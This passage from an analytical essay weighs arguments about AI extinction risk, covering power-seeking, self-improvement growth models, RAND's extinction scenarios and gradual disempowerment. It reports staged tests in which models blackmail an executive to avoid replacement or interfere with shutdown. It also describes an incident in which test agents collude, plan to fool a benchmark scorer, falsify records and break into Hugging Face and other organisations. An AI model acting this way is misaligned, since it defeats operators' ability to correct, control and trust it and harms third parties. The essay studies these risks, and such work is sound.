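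They are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also implies that a very intelligent system could lack that wish. But the argument for power-seeking doesn't depend on it, as the agent in the toy case shows. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun in a 2019 debate on Facebook, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

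LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This answers the example better than the remark about evolution does. It also makes the disagreement easier to test, because the question becomes whether developers can keep an AI system's goals limited and its safeguards effective while it works. Training is itself a kind of selection, so developers who reward agents for finishing difficult tasks may get agents that persist when they ought to stop, even without anything like an animal's survival instinct.

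### Models acting against their operators in staged tests

Researchers have also put models in fictional situations where obeying their operators would be to their disadvantage. The best-known study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), tested 16 models from several companies. In its main scenario, a model worked as an email agent at an invented company, usually with a harmless business goal. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was going to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to protect itself. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%.

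These percentages do not measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and put the threat of replacement and the compromising secret close together in a short set of messages. A model trained on many novels might produce blackmail because it is the obvious next step in such a story. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and reported that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

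In a further test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being evaluated. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This is some evidence that it wasn't just playing along with a story, but it isn't decisive. The runs were grouped by what the model said, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. The gap is also an example of evaluation awareness.

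Shutdown tests were similarly hard to interpret. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Confusion about conflicting instructions could therefore explain much of what looked like self-preservation. Palisade's later tests weakened that explanation, because some models still interfered when explicitly told not to.

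The staged tests showed that models would harm or disobey their operators in some circumstances without being told to. They did not show whether models would do anything similar when nobody had arranged the circumstances to provoke it.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The explanation later that month, as given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

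METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. AI systems did much of the reading.

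OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But some had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they found a way to communicate while looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually communicated, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

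Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the automated scorer to check their method and disqualify them. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

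The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. This matters for Thorstad's argument that language models are less prone to exploit badly specified goals. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether a superintelligence trying to cure cancer quickly should give everyone tumours for its research, an example from Russell. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The July agents also knew that their attack was wrong, but they went ahead anyway. Their attack was far less serious than mass murder, and a model might refuse to kill people but be willing to hack a company. Even so, a model's ability to explain why an action is wrong is weak evidence that it won't take that action.

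Two other details make the agents' aims harder to describe. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agents had done, although METR found only small tests of this kind. When the agents explained their interest in tampering, they always wrote about deceiving the scorer, not people. Some agents also risked ruining their own tasks to give the group useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that, and METR attributes the behaviour partly to a general inclination to help other agents. These agents also did not put their own survival first, since several crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments.

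### Other unauthorised actions in 2026

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations. The breaches, some as early as April, happened during tests that Anthropic had configured wrongly. They are harder to interpret than the attack on Hugging Face, because a model in a hacking test might mistake a real organisation for part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test runs. The count indicates that such actions are not isolated events in testing, but it is not evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve.

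The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Together, these cases weaken the objection that models misbehave only in contrived stories. But most of the detailed evidence still comes from tests, and hacking tests reward an agent for getting past barriers, so they may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in ordinary work such as handling invoices.

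### What cheating reveals about an agent's aims

The attack on Hugging Face was an elaborate case of reward hacking, which researchers have seen in much simpler systems for years. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible. It put a bucket over its head so that it could no longer see the plants, and stopped watering them. The agent had found an easier way to get its reward, which gives no reason to think it had wider ambitions.

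The July agents went much further, but their goal still seems to have been a passing score, for themselves or for other agents. They were clearly misaligned, since OpenAI did not want them to cooperate, cheat or attack another company. They were also power-seeking in a limited sense, in that they gained unauthorised access to systems because this might help with their tasks. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behaviour even in agents with no wish to dominate. The agents' behaviour is therefore evidence against the view that power-seeking exists only in philosophers' thought experiments.

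There is no comparable evidence that the agents had a stable aim of gaining power. To show that, investigators would need to see agents pursue access or resources across many tasks and keep them even when they were of no use for the task. Stronger evidence would be agents giving up some of their score to gain power they could use later. The July records describe one set of tests over less than a week, in which nearly everything the agents did had some connection to the scorer. METR's investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

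The absence of such evidence is only moderately reassuring. An agent with long-term aims would have good reason to hide them, so investigators might find little evidence of them. An agent can also be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake, if its task is important enough to it and people are in the way. For example, seven hundred agents attacked a company over a benchmark score, and no one has found that they had any larger ambition.

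Training could also turn a means into an end. In an experiment Thorstad describes, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that more capable models, with much broader training, are less likely to make this kind of mistake, and no known case comes close to the scale that the extinction argument requires. But access to computer systems is useful for many tasks, as keys were for opening chests. If developers keep rewarding agents that succeed by gaining extra access, some agents may come to seek access even when no task requires it.

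## Checking whether AI could rapidly improve itself

Developers who find a dangerous tendency in a model can restrict the model, retrain it or stop using it. These responses take time, and the faster AI improves, the less time developers have. Suppose a company needs six months to find and fix a flaw. If AI capability doubles every year, the newest systems will be about 1.4 times as capable when the fix is ready. If capability doubles every month, they will be 64 times as capable, and a fix designed for the old systems may not work on the new ones.

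The usual reason for expecting such fast growth is recursive self-improvement. AI already helps to build better AI, so the disagreement is about whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner, and how long that would continue.

### From Good to Chalmers

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

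That conclusion requires a further assumption. A machine might build a successor 10% better than itself, which builds one 5% better, which builds one 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, yet none is ever 22% better than the first.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. If it holds, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to at least another 10% gain. As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

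In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that one case from the earliest days of computing can't show that gains stay proportionate through many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a model with much faster growth, in which capability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. Bostrom supported this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he supposed had taken a roughly constant research effort. But Thorstad points out that by 2014, a doubling took about 18 times as much research as in 1971.

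### A simple growth model

Economists use a simple model to work out when improvement would speed up. Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In this model, AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do each month grows in proportion to their capability.

Each doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI systems are also twice as capable, so they do the research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

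2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| *r* | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 13th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | about 35 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 3 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The acceleration can be gradual. With *r* = 1.2, the doubling time takes nearly seven years to fall to three months. The same model implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years, which is impossible, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

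The model's most important simplification is that computing power stays fixed. Companies keep buying chips, which would make progress faster than the model implies. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and the model doesn't account for the possibility that a growing AI workforce would run short of them. It also treats capability as a single number, keeps *r* constant, leaves out the time it takes to train an AI system, and assumes that AI does all the research.

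### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better?

Thorstad argues that predicting an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He doubts it mainly because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. For example, in the 1950s a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.

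However, this doesn't settle the question, because a lower value of *r* already represents harder research. Chips kept improving even as each doubling took more work, because companies increased their research effort. An AI workforce might grow fast enough to keep AI improving in the same way.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how big that workforce could be. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion word fragments a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that expert-level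 AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models.

They also report estimates of *r* by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, with two of the three 90% intervals extending below 1 and the lowest reaching 0.38. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly during the period they cover and may have caused some of the progress attributed to research.

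Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates and a first doubling of 4.5 months to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. They assume that doubling the research effort more than doubles the rate of progress, although extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. With the same *r*, the simple model above gives about 23 months. Either would be a drastic acceleration, but much slower than what Bostrom called a "fast" takeoff, which would take minutes, hours or days.

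### Bottlenecks

Thorstad next objects that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

That limit rises if the slow part shrinks. If the slow part is one-hundredth of the process, the maximum speedup is a hundredfold. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this idea to a model where some research tasks always need people. In this model, progress can still accelerate without more chips or researchers if the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of research it does with each unit of computing power both grow fast enough. If only the amount per unit grows, the tasks that need people limit progress, while if only the share grows, AI has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

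A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure mostly reflects great uncertainty about how quickly AI gets cheaper to run for a given task. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations where this rate was slowest, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow as fast as the models they are meant to improve. But the limit is much weaker if small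 experiments predict what will work in large models. Nobody has published the data needed to determine which is the case.

Training time could also be a bottleneck. Training runs can last three months or more, and the thirteenth doubling in the example with *r* = 1.2 takes three months. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, but it is unclear how much progress they could make that way.

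### What more intelligence would buy

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

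This is a good objection to treating chip counts as a measure of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to estimates based on how much research AI systems can do, but those have a similar problem. Tadepalli points out that in the standard growth model, a large enough group of first-year students would do better AI research than one outstanding researcher. Counting millions of AI "researchers" may therefore overstate what they could discover.

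Even a highly intelligent researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that search for useful discoveries by testing ideas one at a time. An agent that always picked the best available idea needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. This result depends on the assumption that intelligence doesn't shorten tests, but a more intelligent scientist might design a quicker test or replace it with a calculation. Still, AI would plausibly advance faster in software than in biology or manufacturing. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital.

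### Measurements from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's rating, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

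The increase is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If people still do the hardest part of the research, progress may depend mainly on them. Anthropic also reported in a system card, a safety report on a model, that it found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much each extra point would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They estimated that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, a return of about 1. Multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. If *x* is the productivity gain per point,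 acceleration therefore requires

1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, or *x* greater than about 15%.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if the entire gain came from those 16 points, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and they think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

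Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet crossed the threshold, but think newer systems are probably close. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Because the evidence is incomplete, they want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

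The published measurements don't justify that much confidence. They show AI doing a growing share of research, but not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. If one begins, it may be limited to some skills. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and its own algorithms while progressing more slowly on work that is harder to check. Such a system might not have the judgement or persuasive ability that many takeover scenarios require.

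### Does the extinction argument need an explosion?

The extinction argument still applies if progress is gradual, because none of Carlsmith's six premises requires AI to improve suddenly. Gradual progress can also be fast. If *r* = 1 and capability doubles every 12 months, the doubling time stays constant, but capability still grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

Gradual progress does make some parts of the argument harder to defend. Thorstad notes that it gives people more time to react and competing projects more time to catch up, so a single AI system is less likely to dominate the world. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a single system doing so, however. Gradual progress also strengthens Kraus's reply that developers could learn from each generation of AI, as long as the systems aren't hiding their flaws.

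People might also waste the time. Bodkin and colleagues warn that AI may produce more work than people can review long before it produces work that experts can't understand. A person can approve research without understanding it when Claude "leads" the work. If companies get used to this, they could lose the ability to notice problems even while AI improves steadily.

Thorstad also questions whether acting now is urgent if the danger is far off, because today's safety methods may not suit later kinds of AI, and later generations will know more. This objection was stronger when he made it in 2024 than it is now, when AI does a substantial part of the research at a leading company.

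His other objection is stronger. Without an intelligence explosion, we have less reason to assume that AI will have almost unlimited powers, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and making money, could cause it. Thorstad points out that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

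## Tracing the routes from an AI failure to extinction

Anyone who argues that dangerous AI could lead to extinction has to explain how a dangerous system would cause a global catastrophe and how that catastrophe would then kill everyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous, but their attack was nowhere near a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one definition of a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills 10 million people, which would still leave 799 of every 800 people alive.

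To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Efforts to stop it would also have to fail. The worst disasters in history fell well short of this. By one estimate, diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. One disputed model predicts that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and leave about three billion alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several such threats together.

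### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction, setting aside whether it would try to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

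Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A disease would have to kill all but one person in two million to leave only 4,000.

The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone or contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

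They could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an attacker would have to find and kill them after the pandemic had spread. An AI doing this would also have to keep working after the people who ran its power supply and data centres had died.

The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. Faster ordinary warming would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. According to passages from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers considered the more powerful gases a true extinction threat but were unsure what AI would contribute to it. Someone would have to organise production on an enormous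 scale without being discovered and stopped.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control over important physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people.

They thought an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

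The three scenarios look more dangerous in combination. A pathogen would not have to kill nearly everyone if a second attack killed the survivors, and a small population living in ruins would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The researchers acknowledged both points but judged each scenario separately, so their conclusions probably understate the danger from a determined attacker.

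### Taking control before killing anyone

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, objects to RAND's starting point. It argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one for every 7,800 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

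The example leaves out that the German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and that the occupation ended five years later with Germany's defeat. An AI would need a substitute for an occupying army and would have to prevent people from ever regaining control. Still, the Observatory is right that killing everyone directly is harder than taking control, and RAND's study did not test whether AI could permanently disempower people.

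The Observatory also points out that a very advanced AI would not be limited to three familiar methods. Other methods are hard to assess because no study can test a weapon that nobody has imagined. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of extinction. If he is right, RAND's findings on nuclear war give little reason to think the total risk is low.

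### Does the AI have to want extinction?

News reports such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) often describe two main dangers: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes four causes: malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AI. RAND concluded that extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless some actor intended it, but that actor could be a person rather than an AI.

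Malicious use can involve an AI with no harmful goals of its own. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to kill everyone except its own members, killed 13 people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. An obedient AI might help a similar group kill far more, though the group would still have to reach isolated survivors to cause extinction. Such groups are rare, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that only one has to act. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 groups had the means to cause a catastrophe and each independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 63%.

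Companies or countries in a race take risks that none of them would choose if their rivals stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, would be dangerous even if the AGI obeyed its owners. A country might start a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI first, or a small group might use an obedient AGI to dominate the world. RAND's findings suggest that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but permanent rule by such a group would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

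Organisational failures are accidents like Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An AI company might leak a dangerous model, fail to protect it from thieves or suppress its employees' warnings. It is hard to see how such an accident could cause extinction by itself, because people could respond once they saw the damage. It is more likely to start another route, for example if a malicious group obtains a stolen model or a misaligned model escapes.

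Rogue AI is the cause closest to the one that Carlsmith and Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Scher and colleagues noted that even a rogue AI might kill people as a side effect of some other project. RAND's claim that an AI must intend extinction makes sense for a pandemic, where someone has to hunt down the last survivors. It doesn't apply to ÓhÉigeartaigh's example of an AI that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether people survive. But such an AI would have to be too powerful for anyone to interrupt a project of that size, so this route depends heavily on superintelligence.

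### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route that requires no attack, sudden leap in AI's abilities or conspiracy among AI systems to gain power. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. In the United States, wages equal about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even dictators need enough people to cooperate.

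Suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep their human staff lose business to companies that switch to AI. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments begin to get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes these changes harder to reverse.

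Every AI system in this scenario could be doing exactly what its owner wants, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems is not enough.

They also argue that dependence on people has limited how bad institutions can get. An ideology that destroyed all its followers would have nobody left to spread it, and a government that starved all its workers would collapse. If AI systems could spread the ideology and do the work, those limits would disappear.

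In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or government payments, but lose their influence over the economy. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar route from widespread AI use to job losses and then unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

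The milder outcome is easier to believe. An economy rich enough to replace all human workers could probably feed everyone with a small part of its output. Extinction would happen only if almost nobody with power, human or AI, was willing to spend that much and people could not force them to. One researcher behind the theory is much less hopeful, writing in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that disempowerment and extinction, whether fast or gradual, could be "more likely than not".

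### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A society that could normally survive a financial crisis or a cyberattack might not survive one after years of manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption had destroyed trust in its institutions.

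If Kasirzadeh is right, work on disinformation or surveillance, which people often treat as separate from existential risk, could also reduce that risk. Her route ends with institutions failing, whereas in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, institutions may keep working very efficiently without serving people.

The claim that society could never recover is the hardest part of the accumulative route to defend. Weakened institutions might make a collapse more likely, but survivors could still rebuild unless something prevented them. However, a collapsed civilisation would be less able to cope with a pandemic or another disaster, so an accumulative process could make extinction more likely without causing it directly.

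A common classification, which ÓhÉigeartaigh attributes to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, divides defences against extinction into prevention, response and resilience. The table gives examples for each route.

| Route | Steps it needs | Human responses that could stop it | Would the end state be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause a pandemic | A group wants extinction; AI gives it the means; the disease spreads worldwide; someone kills the isolated survivors | Restricting dangerous models; disease surveillance; isolation | Only if too few people survive to revive the species |
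| AI contributes to a nuclear war | AI misleads officials or gains access to weapons; a large war follows; later disasters kill the survivors | Keeping AI out of launch decisions; reducing arsenals; storing food | Probably not, unless later disasters finish off the survivors |
| Someone deliberately overheats the planet | Industrial production on a huge scale; successful concealment | Monitoring and restricting the gases | Yes, if nowhere remains habitable |
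| A misaligned AI takes control | It gains power; people fail to shut it down; it kills them or keeps them powerless | Testing and monitoring; security; shutting it down early | Yes, if people can never regain control |
| A small group rules through obedient AI | It gets far ahead of its rivals; AI replaces the people it would otherwise depend on | Agreements between countries; shared control of the strongest systems | Possibly, if its AI systems can defeat every later challenge |
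| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces most workers; governments and companies stop depending on people; attempts to reverse this fail | Redistribution; laws that keep important decisions with people | Yes, if people lose every means of reversing it; extinction needs further steps |
| Accumulated harms lead to collapse | Institutions weaken; a shock spreads between them; survivors can't rebuild | Repairing institutions; backup supplies of food and power | Only if something prevents recovery |

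### Would people notice a slow catastrophe?

A slow route gives people many chances to intervene. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, largely ignore these chances. Their scenarios include feedback that makes the harms worse, but not feedback that would slow them, such as strikes, protests and political movements. He doubts that people would become powerless without at least attempting a major revolt.

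His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He also points out that many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries will probably respond differently. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely.

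Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because those who resisted would lose out to competitors who didn't. A country that protected human jobs could end up poorer and weaker than its rivals. The Luddites are also a poor example of successful resistance, since they failed to stop the machines. Workers later won better conditions partly because employers still needed them and could not ignore a strike. If AI could do their jobs, a strike would be much less effective.

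Timing therefore matters. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People would have the most bargaining power while they were doing well and had little reason to protest. Jedlička's best answer is that people also act on what they expect, as when customers empty a bank because they think it will fail. Hollywood writers, for instance, demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike, long before it could replace most of them. But Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and protecting one profession is much easier than keeping a whole economy dependent on people.

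## Weighing the case against giving extinction priority

Some critics of the extinction argument, such as El Louadi, deny that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. Others accept some risk but think governments and researchers should prioritize other problems, such as fraud, bias or job losses. Proof that the risk was serious would refute only the first group.

### AI as normal technology

The best-developed alternative to the extinction argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They reject predictions of an all-powerful superintelligence but accept that people could use AI to cause catastrophic harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but gradually. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

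Their reason is that a technology passes through several stages at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies build it into products, such as an editor that writes code. People then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last two stages, which they call diffusion, are usually the slowest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But that share rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so some of these delays can end quickly.

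Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it. This gives society many chances to influence the results, even if AI learns to improve itself. For instance, a drug that AI designed in a minute would still have to go through clinical trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the extinction argument puts too much weight on intelligence, when what matters is power, the ability to change the world. People get most of their power from tools and knowledge rather than biology, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. However, this comparison is reassuring only if people can trust their tools. If the tools share the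 misalignment of the system they are meant to contain, people have less power than they think.

For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate claim, that people can control AI systems without first aligning them. They think this requires no scientific breakthrough and doesn't look particularly hard. They acknowledge that a reader could accept their view of the economy but reject this claim. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects may start gradually but not stay gradual, so a gradual start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

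### Resilience or prevention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he asks whether AI is normal in other respects, and he thinks that its unpredictable new abilities may justify government limits on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

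Kapoor and Narayanan compare limits on access to powerful AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort has been extremely costly, but it has partly worked because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rival countries can match the best models within months. A policy that relies on keeping dangerous AI from people who would misuse it could therefore fail all at once. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. For example, if software owners fix flaws quickly, an attacker with a powerful model has fewer ways in.

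They accept some restrictions but want stronger justification for rules that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. Voluntary testing before release raises little concern on any of these counts, and they think it could give defenders useful time to prepare.

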